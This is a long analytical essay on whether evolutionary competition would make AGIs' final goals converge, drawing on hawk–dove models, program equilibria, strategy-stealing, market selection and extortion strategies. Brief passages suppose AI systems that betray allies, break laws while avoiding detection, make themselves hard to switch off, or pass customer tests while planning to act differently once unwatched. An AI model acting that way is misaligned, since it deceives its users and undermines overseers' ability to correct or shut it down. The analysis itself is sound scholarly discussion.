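Wang and Wu call a type dominant if it earns at least as much as any single rival type in every stable outcome, whether it is common or rare. A dominant type doesn't have to earn more than its rivals, so they need not disappear. When types are visible, parochial and morally constrained types can coexist indefinitely because each averages half of the largest possible total.

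A population can also be stable when agents favour the other type over their own. In another of Wang and Wu's examples, people play a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators earn 4 each and two defectors earn 3 each. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 1. The population is split equally between two types. Each person is selfish towards their own type but cares as much about a partner of the other type as about themselves. They all pair up with the other type, cooperate and earn 4, and no small group of newcomers can do better. If one type becomes more common, its surplus members have to pair with each other, and they defect and earn 3. Selection then brings the two types back to equal numbers.

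## Whether selection leaves one type or several

Wang and Wu's two types stay at equal numbers because whichever becomes more common earns less. Biologists call a type's success frequency-dependent when it depends on how common the type is. If success falls as a type spreads, selection can preserve a mixture of types, and their utility functions may differ substantially.

Miller and colleagues concede that selection may leave several types. In their example, an AGI's utility function is either Aggressive or Passive. An Aggressive AGI gets its way against a Passive one, but two Aggressive AGIs waste resources fighting each other, so some of each type survive.

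They give no numbers, but the description fits the fighting contest from Alger and Weibull's survey, which biologists call the hawk–dove game. Hawks always fight and doves always back down. The payoffs are the same as before: two hawks get −1 each, two doves get 2 each, and when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. If a share *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages 4 − 5*h* and a dove averages 2 − 2*h*. Both average 0.67 when *h* is two-thirds.

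This mixture alone is weak evidence against convergence, because a single type could replace it. A population of *Homo economicus* in which each agent fights at random two-thirds of the time would have just as many fights and earn the same. Stronger evidence would be a case where the survivors have to want different things.

### Hawks among calculators

Banerjee and Weibull (1995), in *Evolutionary Selection and Rational Behavior*, studied populations that mix *Homo economicus* with types committed to one action. In Alger and Weibull's version of this result, everyone can see everyone else's type, so *Homo economicus* backs down from committed hawks.

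| Share of hawks | Average payoff of a hawk | Average payoff of *Homo economicus* |
|---|---|---|
| almost 0 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 77% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 90% | −0.5 | 0.07 |

*Homo economicus* earns nothing from hawks and 2/3 from its own type, so it averages (2/3)(1 − *h*). This equals the hawks' average of 4 − 5*h* when their share *h* is 10/13, or about 77%, and both types then earn 2/13. Hawks earn less than *Homo economicus* above that share and more below it, so selection pushes their share back toward 10/13.

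Everyone is much worse off than in a population of *Homo economicus* alone, where each would earn 2/3. Players choose to fight 136 times out of 169, or about 80% of the time, compared with 67% before the hawks arrived. (Alger and Weibull write that behaviour in the mixture is the same as in the population without hawks, and that the latter is efficient. Neither remark fits their payoffs, since two doves would earn 2 each.)

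If types were hidden, hawks would have no such advantage. *Homo economicus* would fight less often to offset the hawks, and everyone would earn 0.67 as long as hawks were less than two-thirds of the population. So the visibility that Miller and colleagues rely on also makes the population split here.

Banerjee and Weibull show that a population of *Homo economicus* alone is unstable in any game with a "bully" strategy, which earns more against each of its best replies than those replies earn against it. But the 10/13 mixture is stable only against hawks, doves and *Homo economicus*. A newcomer that backed down from hawks and visibly fought everyone else would get 4 from each *Homo economicus* and nothing from hawks, for an average of 12/13, six times what the residents earn. In the model of Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, where newcomers can have any utility function, the mixture could not last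 because it is inefficient.

Agents that choose their own goals can also end up different. If two AGIs each decide whether to become a visible hawk or remain *Homo economicus*, the best reply to a hawk is to remain *Homo economicus*, for a payoff of 0 instead of −1, and the best reply to *Homo economicus* is to become a hawk, for a payoff of 4. One AGI therefore rewrites itself and the other doesn't, even if they started out identical. *Delegation and Strategic Compensation in Tournaments* describes a similar possibility for two owners whose managers compete in a tournament. In the symmetric equilibrium both managers maximise profit, but there are also equilibria in which one owner rewards sales and the other penalises them.

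### Types that help or hurt themselves by spreading

A type can also become more successful as it spreads. *The Evolution of Reciprocal Preferences in a Haystack Model* compares people who like to reward good behaviour with people who like to punish bad behaviour. In the model, people live in randomly formed groups and adapt to whoever is in their group, though they can't see individual preferences. Rewarders survive only alongside selfish people, while punishers either disappear or take over completely.

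When there are many rewarders, selfish people behave well to collect the rewards but give none themselves, so they do better than the rewarders. When punishers are rare, they have many people to punish and little influence on them. But once punishers are common, almost everyone behaves well, so punishers rarely have to act and their taste for punishment puts them at almost no disadvantage.

Rewarders can enter a selfish population, and their presence helps punishers, who then crowd out everyone else. The population therefore looks like a stable mixture early on but ends up with only punishers.

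*Evolution of discrimination in populations at equilibrium between selfishness and altruism* models a biological population in which selfish and altruistic individuals coexist stably because additional help is worth less and less. When some altruists began to choose whom they helped, selfish individuals gained less. The selfish individuals died out in some cases and survived alongside the discriminating altruists in others. So a stable mixture may last only until a more selective type appears.

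### Splitting and cycling

Even a population that is clearly converging may later split. Biologists call this evolutionary branching, and a small made-up example shows how it works.

Pairs of people maintain a boat they share. Each person has a fixed taste for the work, which determines an effort *x* between 0 and 1. If their total effort is *s*, each gains 4*s* − *s*² from the boat's condition. A person who puts in *x* loses 3.5*x* − 1.5*x*², which grows more slowly as *x* rises because additional work gets easier once the tools are out.

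If everyone puts in 0.3, each person earns 1.125, and a newcomer who puts in 0.4 earns 1.15. If everyone puts in 0.7, each earns 1.925, and a newcomer who puts in 0.6 earns 1.95. Selection that works in small steps therefore moves the population towards 0.5 from both sides. But 0.5 is the worst amount to put in when everyone else puts in 0.5. It earns 1.625, while a newcomer who puts in either 0.4 or 0.6 earns 1.63.

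The population now splits into people who like the work more and people who like it less. The groups move apart until half the people put in 1 and the other half put in nothing, and everyone gets an average payoff of 1.5. Someone who measured tastes only while the population was still approaching 0.5 would have reported convergence on a single utility function and predicted that it would continue.

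In other cases the population never settles. Suppose people play a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, but some are hermits who refuse to play. A hermit and anyone paired with one each get 1.5.

Among cooperators, a defector earns 4 instead of 2, so defectors spread. Among defectors, a hermit earns 1.5 instead of 1, so hermits spread. Among hermits, everyone earns about 1.5, but two cooperators who meet earn 2, so cooperators slowly spread until there are enough of them for defectors to spread again. As long as a few of each type keep appearing, no type can stay in the majority permanently.

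Cycles don't always continue. In rock-paper-scissors, if a winner gains more than a loser loses, the swings in how common each move is die down until a third of the population plays each one. If a loser loses more, the swings grow. AGIs that could rewrite themselves might go through such a cycle without any of them dying, by changing their goals whenever the most common goal changed.

As with hawks and doves, one flexible type could sometimes replace several rigid ones. The boat owners could all have the same preferences and toss a coin to decide whether to do a full share of the work or none, and they would still average 1.5. So branching and cycling in behaviour don't prove that utility functions have to differ, but they do show that we can't infer from the direction in which a population is moving that its members will end up alike.

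### Uniform populations that differ from one another

Selection can also make each population uniform without making different populations alike. Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann point out that in evolutionary game theory it matters whether people meet members of their own population or of another.

Suppose buyers play the hawk–dove game only with sellers, and everyone is a fixed hawk or dove. If 70% of sellers are hawks, a hawkish buyer's average payoff is 0.5 and a dovish buyer's is 0.6, so the share of doves among buyers grows. Sellers then gain more from being hawks, and as more sellers are hawks, the share of doves among buyers grows further. In the end every seller is a hawk who earns 4 and every buyer is a dove who earns nothing. If more of the buyers had been hawks at the start, the buyers could have ended up as hawks and the sellers as doves.

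Tu and Juang find that when preferences are visible, each population in a stable state gets the same payoff in every match. But a game may have many efficient ways of dividing payoffs between populations, and efficiency alone doesn't determine which one they will reach. With three or more populations, even an efficient strict equilibrium can be unstable, because newcomers can appear in several populations at once and change the outcome together.

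Games can have far more equilibria when agents can make detailed commitments. In the duopoly, contracts that only weighed profit against sales led to a single result. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that with richer contracts, any Pareto optimal outcome, one that can't be improved for one player without hurting another, can become the unique equilibrium of a game between the players' agents. Game theorists call results of this type folk theorems. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes the 1991 result as a partial folk theorem and proves a broader one. If players can make commitments that depend on each other's commitments, every feasible pair of payoffs can be an equilibrium, provided neither player gets less than it could guarantee itself.

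In program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it acts. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players submit the same program. It cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else, so both players cooperate and earn 2. A player who submitted any other program would face defection and earn at most 1.

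But the same threat can support almost any other arrangement. Suppose the program cooperates with copies of itself only 10% of the time. Two copies earn only 1.19 each, but a player who switches programs gets at most 1. The programs can also treat the two players unequally. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other defects 45% of the time. The first earns 1.1 and the second earns 2.9, but the first has no reason to switch, because switching would earn at most 1.

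*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* reports that Tennenholtz proved this for two-player games in general, and it gives an even more general theorem for programs whose payoffs shrink the longer they compute.

Comparing programs character by character is fragile, since a stray comma would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. More realistically, a program could simulate the other one to see how it behaves. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, such programs support a wide range of equilibria, but they support all of Tennenholtz's only if they share random numbers.

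### Preferences about other agents' preferences

A utility function can have much the same effect as a program that recognises copies of itself. *Evolutionary stability of discrimination under observability* (Herold and Kuzmics, 2009) changes one assumption in the model of Dekel and colleagues by letting an agent's preferences depend on the type of agent it is dealing with.

An agent of a "fully discriminating" type has preferences that lead it to play the game in a particular way when it meets its own type. When it meets any other type, it wants only to minimize the other agent's material payoff.

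Suppose that such a population plays the prisoner's dilemma and that its members cooperate with each other only 10% of the time, earning 1.19 each. The residents defect against every newcomer. If newcomers always cooperate with each other and make up 1% of the population, they earn 1.01, while the residents still earn nearly 1.19. The newcomers would have to reach about 16% of the population before they earned more than the residents. If the residents ignored what type they were dealing with, newcomers with a secret handshake could displace them.

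Herold and Kuzmics prove that when visibility is good enough, any outcome can be stable in this way if everyone plays the same strategy and earns more than they could guarantee themselves. In the hawk–dove game, a player can guarantee itself 0 by backing down. So the game that produced the 10/13 mixture can also support a uniform population of peaceful agents who earn 2 each, or one of quarrelsome agents who fight each other 80% of the time and earn 0.08 each. Herold and Kuzmics therefore expect separate societies to have different "cultures".

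They also give a reason to doubt the stability of agents whose preferences don't depend on the other agent's type. Suppose everyone in a population cooperates and earns 2. A newcomer also cooperates with everyone present, but would do anything to benefit a certain type of agent that doesn't exist yet. This preference has no effect on its payoff, so selection doesn't remove it, and the newcomer's type can become common by chance. If the favoured type then appears, it can defect against everyone and earn 4.

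The fully discriminating type avoids this because it treats even near-copies of itself as enemies. This is one of the few models in which competition leaves exactly one utility function, rather than several that lead to the same behaviour. Each population converges completely, but which utility function it converges on depends on which type became established first. That type gets good treatment from its own kind by being hostile to everyone else.

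These results hold only if agents can recognise each other's types and those types can't be faked. Banerjee and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection with Discriminating Players*, studied agents who respond to a visible characteristic of their opponent and found that selection remains closely tied to Nash equilibria. Herold and Kuzmics describe a later version of that work in which the characteristic can be a message that anyone can send, so a defector could send the residents' message and exploit them. The stable payoffs then have to be averages of payoffs from Nash equilibria, which in the prisoner's dilemma leaves only mutual defection. Unreliable signals therefore reduce the number of possible outcomes, but they also remove the benefit of having a visible utility function.

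### One function for every environment

Miller and colleagues also consider that the best utility function might depend on where an AGI is, with one best near a black hole and another in the space between galaxies. They suggest there could still be a single "meta utility function" that specifies the best utility function for every environment, and that an AGI might save memory by storing only the part it needs. AGIs in different places would then want different things but follow the same overall rule.

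Whether this rescues the hypothesis depends on what counts as an environment. If the environment includes features such as the available resources, the number of rivals and how well agents can see each other, the idea can be tested. Bester and Güth's formula, which predicts people's altruism or spite from how their efforts affect each other, is a small example of a meta utility function.

However, the formula works only if altruism and spite are the traits that vary, since the same payoffs led to optimists in the model of Heifetz and colleagues. *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (Jan_Kulveit and rosehadshar, 2023) makes a similar point about animals. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors, but their bodies are similar because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. The similarity also depends on both being vertebrates, since invertebrates in the same conditions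 don't develop that shape. A useful meta utility function would likewise have to specify which AGIs it applies to.

The essay also argues that similarity is not always due to convergence. Many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so we can infer little from the number of hoofed animals about whether others would evolve hooves. If most surviving AGIs were copies of one early success, their shared utility function would likewise be weak evidence that competition leads to it.

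The meta utility function explains less if the environment includes what the other agents want. An AGI that followed it would then behave however the agents around it demand, whether they punish everyone who isn't peaceful in their way or everyone who isn't quarrelsome in their way. According to Herold and Kuzmics, when agents play many different games and know which one they are in, a discriminating type can stabilise any combination of outcomes across the games, as long as the average payoff is above what a player could guarantee itself overall. Two societies could thus have different sets of rules covering every environment, both of them stable.

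The hawk mixture causes another problem, because hawks and *Homo economicus* do equally well in the same place among the same neighbours. The function could assign each AGI a 10/13 probability of becoming a hawk, but the AGIs would then end up with different final goals even though they all followed the same rule.

Defining the shared utility function as "adopt whichever utility function survives here" would avoid all these difficulties, but then the claim that agents converge would predict nothing. It would be true of any set of survivors, whether they all wanted paperclips or each wanted something different.

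The meta function would also be a poor utility function for an AGI to have. An AGI that visibly did whatever helped it survive would back down whenever it met a committed hawk, and hawks would take advantage of it. To benefit from being a hawk, it would have to give up its ability to reconsider. Miller and colleagues suggest that AGIs might delete the unused parts of the meta function to save memory, but an AGI that needs others to believe its commitments has a stronger reason to delete those parts. After that, the meta function that the AGIs supposedly share might not exist in any of them.

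## Whether competition must change final goals or only behaviour

Even if competition leaves only one way of behaving, the surviving agents may want different things, because selection acts on what agents do. An AGI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks both need energy, computers and allies. If there is a best way to get these, both can adopt it, and they will act differently only once they start making paperclips or thumbtacks.

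Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave this idea its usual name. It concerns people competing with AIs that don't share their goals. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much influence. "Stealing" a strategy means copying it. The term comes from an argument about games like noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too.

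If every agent can copy every strategy, competition puts no pressure on final goals. Behaviour and instrumental goals would converge, but final goals would stay as varied as they were at the start. Miller and colleagues' hypothesis would then be wrong even if all the surviving AGIs behaved alike.

### Growing first and spending later

Carl Shulman worked out this objection for two civilisations that colonise space: the Eudaimonians, who want to fill star systems with happy people, and the Locusts, who only want to spread. He argues that the Eudaimonians can spread almost as fast, because they can wait until they reach the most distant accessible galaxies before creating any happy people. Their probes have to carry enormous amounts of data anyway, and the extra instructions might slow them down by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind by the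 time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years.

An agent that spends wealth on its goal while competing ends up much poorer than one that saves. Suppose two agents start with equal wealth and earn the same returns, but one of them spends 1% of its wealth every year on paperclips. After 500 years, it has about 0.7% as much wealth as the other (0.99⁵⁰⁰). If it spent only 0.1% a year, it would have 61% as much. If it saved everything for 500 years, it would be as rich as its rival and could then spend its wealth on paperclips.

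So the objection works only for goals that an agent can postpone. A paperclip maximiser may not care when the paperclips exist, but a baker who wants her neighbours to eat good bread has to bake while they are alive. Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai discuss a similar problem in the comments on Christiano's post. Christiano accepts that people who care less about the long term than their competitors will have less influence over it, but he sees this as a one-time loss that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Dai replies that a one-time loss could still mean losing much of the universe's potential value.

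Spending must also become safe at some point. In Shulman's example, it does because the expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years permanently out of reach. If space were endless and full of resources, the Locusts' tiny advantage would eventually let them surround the Eudaimonians and take nearly everything.

It is hard to see when an AGI whose final goal is to make paperclips could start making them in a hyper-competitive environment. If it would die from falling slightly behind, it could never start, and it would behave exactly like an agent that valued only survival. Its final goal could still matter a great deal to its neighbours if the competition ever eased.

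### What markets select

Economists have studied a version of this question about firms and profit. Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that the firms in an industry can look as if they maximise profit even if none of them tries to. He imagined thousands of drivers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road it was could predict where the cars still running would be without knowing anything about the drivers' plans. Milton Friedman used similar reasoning in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. He argued that firms that happen to act as if they maximise profit will prosper and the others will lose their resources, whatever their owners intend.

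Neither argument gives a reason to expect owners to have the same final goals. But when Lawrence Blume and David Easley modelled selection among investors in 1992, they found that investors' goals can affect which of them succeed. In their model, if everyone saves the same share of their wealth, investors who maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth end up with nearly all the wealth.

Suppose an investor can repeatedly stake part of her wealth on an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning. If she always stakes a share *f*, the logarithm of her wealth grows by an average of 0.6 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.4 ln(1 − *f*) per bet.

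| Share staked | Growth in expected wealth per bet | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin at the first loss |

Long-run growth is highest if she stakes 20%. Expected wealth grows fastest if she stakes everything, but only because of a shrinking chance of an enormous fortune. After staking everything ten times, she has a 0.6% chance of being 1,024 times as rich and a 99.4% chance of having nothing.

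An agent can be able to copy the winning strategy but have a final goal that gives it a reason not to. If each unit of wealth buys one paperclip, a patient paperclip maximiser that wants the highest expected number of paperclips will stake everything. It could copy the investors who stake 20%, but that would lower the number of paperclips it can expect.

(If a million of these gamblers made independent bets, their combined wealth would actually grow faster than that of a million investors who staked 20%. But after 27 bets, only about one gambler would be left, and the next bet could ruin that one too. If they all bet on the same event, the first loss would ruin them all.)

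Attitudes to risk matter less when investors choose how much to save. A cautious investor earns lower returns but may make up for them by saving more. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that among equally patient investors, those with the most accurate beliefs survive, even if their attitudes to risk differ. Blume and Easley extended this result in 2006. The result depends on complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event.

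The reason is easiest to see with two people who have the same correct beliefs. Each values consumption *t* years from now at βᵗ times its value today, where β is below 1 and is higher for a more patient person. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the utilities they get from consuming *c*₁ and *c*₂. When both have made all the trades they want,

*u*₂′(*c*₂)/*u*₁′(*c*₁) = *k*(β₁/β₂)ᵗ,

where *u*′ is the utility of a little more consumption and *k* is a constant that depends on their initial wealth. If the first person is more patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. The first person can't consume more than the whole economy produces, so if output has an upper limit, *u*₁′ can't fall to zero. That means *u*₂′ has to rise without limit, which happens only if the second person's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

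The shape of the utility functions affects only how long this takes. Suppose β is 0.99 for the patient person and 0.98 for the other, and they begin with equal consumption. If both have *u*′ = 1/*c*, the patient one consumes about 160 times as much after 500 years. If both dislike risk more, with *u*′ = 1/*c*², the ratio is about 13 after 500 years and about 160 after 1,000.

Mistaken beliefs, like impatience, reduce an agent's long-run share of wealth. Someone who bets each year on a fair coin as if it landed heads 60% of the time needs a yearly discount factor (β) of 0.99 to keep up with someone who has accurate beliefs and a β of 0.97.

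These results may not hold if the economy grows forever, because marginal utility *u*₁′ can then fall to zero and attitudes to risk may matter again. If markets are incomplete, someone with wrong beliefs can drive out someone with correct ones, for example by overestimating returns and therefore saving too much. The argument also assumes that having almost nothing is unbearable to everyone, which excludes the paperclip maximiser that stakes all its wealth.

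Market selection therefore does change one part of the surviving utility functions, their degree of patience, since patient people replace impatient ones. But the models don't restrict what the survivors want to consume, which could be bread or paperclips.

### Why copying might not be enough

A patient agent can copy what its competitors do, but other agents may respond to what it plans to do afterwards. Suppose that an AGI intends to cooperate with its allies for 50 years and then take their resources to make paperclips. If the allies can read its goals, they will leave in year 49. The AGI would expect this and turn on them in year 48, so they would leave in year 47, and by the same reasoning the alliance might never begin. An AGI that sincerely valued its allies would not have this problem. Miller and colleagues' argument relies on this advantage, which is a commitment effect.

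However, agents that can see each other's final goals have reason to penalise only the threatening ones. An AGI that planned to spend only its own share of resources on paperclips would be no more threatening than one that planned to spend it on thumbtacks. We should therefore expect the more predatory goals to disappear, but many harmless ones could remain.

An agent also has to preserve its goal while it waits, which may mean passing it on to successors more capable than itself. Checking that each new design still has the goal of making paperclips may make it grow more slowly than an agent that accepts any powerful successor. If checking reduced its growth factor by 1% per generation, the careful agent would have about 0.7% of the careless one's resources after 500 generations, as in the spending example.

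It is uncertain whether checking would take that many resources. Computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors, so they can preserve an instruction far more reliably than animals can preserve a gene. A superintelligent AI might also solve most of the problem once and reuse the solution. But reuse wouldn't help if each new kind of mind needed a new method of checking. The minds being checked would also keep getting more powerful.

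Even if careless agents won, their final goals might not converge. None of them would care what their successors want, so the successors' goals could drift in many directions. Competition would select against preserving goals without selecting for any particular goal.

The most direct argument for convergence is that some goals make their holders better competitors. In *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) discusses "locust-like" agents that value growing and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy speeds up a colony ship enough to raise its chance of winning the next galaxy by 1%. For a paperclip maximiser, this trades a galaxy's worth of paperclips for an expected gain of a hundredth as many, so it would refuse unless more than a hundred galaxies depended on the outcome. A locust would accept because it values burning the galaxy in itself.

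Some goals could put an agent at a disadvantage. According to Carlsmith, an agent that refuses to lie or cause suffering might lose to one that doesn't, and an agent that wants to protect biological humans has to defend something fragile. An agent might also lose because it takes time to reflect on its goals. Carlsmith suspects that selection pushes agents to value instrumental goods like power for their own sake, and he thinks the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways.

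How much this matters depends partly on military technology. If defending a galaxy is much easier than conquering one, a patient agent can keep what it has already claimed. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence is this much easier at perhaps 80%, and estimates that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of people who feel sure about how space warfare would work, which seems reasonable because there is no experience of it to draw on.

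If locusts filled the universe, agents would clearly have converged on a final goal. But locusts value more or less what helps them spread, which makes them close to *Homo economicus* and very unlike the trustworthy agents that Miller and colleagues predict. Anyone who could see a locust's goals would have good reason to join an alliance against it.

### Forecasts of a future without values

Several writers have predicted that competition will eventually eliminate most of what people care about. Robin Hanson argued in 1998 that if nothing can travel faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists behave at the edge of an expanding civilisation. They might burn huge amounts of resources to move slightly faster. But this is a forecast about behaviour, and different final goals could produce the same behaviour. Hanson's colonists could burn a solar system because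 they value burning it for its own sake or because they hope to build something at the end of the journey.

Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2004 that activities such as art and play may have evolved partly because they helped people impress partners and allies. Among artificial minds that can copy themselves, these activities might become hobbies that use up resources and slow reproduction. Even consciousness could disappear if unconscious systems did the same mental work with fewer resources. Bostrom thought that only a "singleton", an authority powerful enough to control competition everywhere, could reliably prevent this.

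Scott Alexander's 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch" popularised the argument that, in any contest for one thing, people who sacrifice something else to get more of it will do better than people who don't. He argued that this continues until everyone has sacrificed everything they can.

Carlsmith thinks the essay fails to separate two problems. In an arms race, every country might prefer to have fewer weapons, and they could all gain by agreeing to limits. The race leaves their final goals intact but makes them spend less on those goals than they would like. But an agreement with locusts is impossible because locusts don't regard the race as a loss. Someone would have to stop them from arising or from growing too powerful, and Carlsmith worries that the control this requires could become oppressive.

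If all the agents in a race wish they could stop, the race has changed only their behaviour, and an agreement to stop would let them go back to pursuing different goals. Their final goals have converged only if no remaining agent would want to stop.

### Could competition create values worth having?

Beren Millidge argued in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025 that these forecasts are too gloomy. His first example is plankton, which have a great many species even though they compete intensely in an ocean that is much the same everywhere. If competition made everything alike, we would expect one "uber-plankton" to have replaced the others. Many species persist because an organism with limited energy can't be good at everything, and each new species creates opportunities for others.

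Plankton presumably have no values, but people do, and Millidge points out that ours also came from competition. Groups whose members cooperate can beat individuals who don't, so affection and friendship spread. Anger helps people punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to explore. Moral rules such as not stealing summarise what usually works when dealing with others. Since AIs would face similar problems, Millidge thinks they might develop values we would recognise.

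He says this requires the agents to have roughly equal power and opportunities to gain from trade, and to remember how others have behaved. They must also be unable to calculate the best action in every situation, so that they benefit from following general rules.

This last condition is close to the centre of the disagreement about final goals. Our ancestors could not work out how many descendants each act of parental care would bring, so evolution favoured parents who loved their children. An AGI that can do such calculations doesn't need love to produce the same behaviour. Millidge concedes that sufficiently powerful AIs might just keep calculating the best time to cheat, even if the answer were always "never".

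A commenter on the talk adds that following a rule is different from valuing what the rule protects. People who learn a rule of thumb because it is useful usually drop it when it stops being useful, as the commenter did with an appointment calendar after someone suggested a better kind. An AI that had learned that friendship is useful would abandon its friends just as easily. On this view, a real friend must value friendship for its own sake, and the commenter sees no reason why competition among clever AIs would produce that.

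Other commenters ask whom the AIs would be friends with, since people cooperate with each other on a vast scale but few other species have benefited from it. A reply defending the talk accepts that competition can produce goodness, as it has in humans, but says that AIs might cooperate without including us or caring about cooperation for its own sake.

I find the plankton less reassuring than the talk suggests, even as evidence against convergence.

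Plankton species survive in different ways, but if we had to describe them as wanting something, we would say that each wants more plankton of its own kind. Agents can behave differently while having the same kind of goal, and identical behaviour can also come from many different goals.

### Selection by customers

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, examine a more immediate version of the argument, made by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks in 2023. He argued that natural selection needs only three things: variation among individuals, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how fast variants spread. AIs could easily meet all three conditions, since developers build new systems from old ones and customers adopt some more widely than others.

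"Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" argues that the AIs that win out under competition will probably be selfish. For example, one company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a competitor tells its AI only to avoid getting caught breaking it. The second AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. If one AI is easy to switch off and another has made itself indispensable, the second is also more likely to still be running in a few years.

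Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour that helps an AI spread at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. So even if competition favours selfish AIs, as he argues, those AIs could have very different final goals. His argument is a reason to worry about how competing AIs will behave, but it doesn't show that their final goals will converge.

Boudry and Friederich object that evolution becomes less Darwinian when intelligent planners direct it. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to the domestication of animals. He argues that people could select AIs for helpfulness, even in a highly competitive market, just as they bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. The two philosophers' paper accepts that AIs which went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be very dangerous. In a blog post with the same title as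 the paper, *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry says that Friederich is much more worried about AI than he is, and hopes that their biases cancelled out.

Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* that three biologists and AI scholars criticised the domestication argument in a paper on "evolvable AI" in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and that he wrote a commentary in response. In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he separates the evolutionary argument from the argument based on instrumental convergence. He says the latter depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

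The comparison with dogs gives a good reason to doubt that market competition must favour selfish AIs, because customers can refuse to buy them. But breeders, like customers, select on behaviour. Hendrycks notes that an AI that only appears useful can spread as well as one that is. A dog that behaves well for years is probably friendly, since it can't plan to behave differently once its owner stops watching. An AI that can make such plans might pass every test its customers set and still have almost any final goal.

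## Simulations of evolving and learning agents

Researchers can solve most of the models so far mathematically to find where a population would settle. They can also simulate a population under selection and see where it settles. These simulations often use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two agents play many rounds and can respond to earlier ones. In the usual version, two cooperators earn 3 each in a round and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing.

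### A strategy for extortion

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) shows that one player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed linear relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. Press and Dyson named strategies that do this "zero-determinant", after a determinant in their proof that has to equal zero.

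Suppose Ann plays one of these strategies against Bob. She cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round. A player's surplus is their payoff in that round minus 1, the payoff from mutual defection.

| Who cooperated last round | Probability that Ann cooperates now | Change from her last move | Ann's surplus | Bob's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
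| only Ann | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| only Bob | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. In every row, the change equals Ann's surplus minus three times Bob's, divided by 26. These changes must average zero in the long run, since Ann's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. Her average surplus is therefore exactly three times Bob's. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) give this simple proof in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*.

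If Bob always cooperates, Ann cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and she averages 3.73 while he averages 1.91. If he tosses a coin every round, she averages 2.56 and he averages 1.52. If he always defects, both end up with 1. Bob does best by always cooperating, even though Ann gets most of the benefit.

Press and Dyson also simulated a Bob who kept making small changes that raised his own score, against an Ann whose strategy gave her five times his surplus. In every run, he ended up cooperating fully, scoring 1.59 to her 3.94. A Bob who understood Ann's strategy could refuse to cooperate and hope that she would relent, but if she never reconsiders, he only hurts himself. Ann benefits from a kind of commitment, which works even if Bob doesn't know what she wants.

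### What happens to extortioners under selection

When two copies of Ann's strategy meet, each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's. This is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so each copy earns 1. As an extortioner multiplies, it therefore meets more copies of itself, which it can't extort.

*Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) simulated 1,024 agents. At each step, every agent played one round with each of eight others, and 0.1% of the agents died. Their replacements were more likely to be offspring of agents with higher scores. The population began as a mixture of a zero-determinant strategy, which holds every partner's average score at 2, and win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 and otherwise switches.

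The zero-determinant strategy wins every match against win-stay-lose-shift, earning about 2.45. But it earns only 2 against itself, while two agents that play win-stay-lose-shift earn 3 each. In a population split equally between the two strategies, zero-determinant agents average about 2.23 and win-stay-lose-shift agents about 2.5. Win-stay-lose-shift drove out the zero-determinant strategy whether zero-determinant agents started as 40% or 60% of the population.

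Hilbe and colleagues allowed any strategy that depends only on the previous round. In their version, helping a partner lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Agents tended to copy higher scorers, and ten million new strategies appeared at random. Extortion did well only in populations of up to about ten. In a group that small, lowering a rival's score can help an agent almost as much as raising its own. The vengeful responder in Huck and Oechssler's example got ahead among ten people in the same way.

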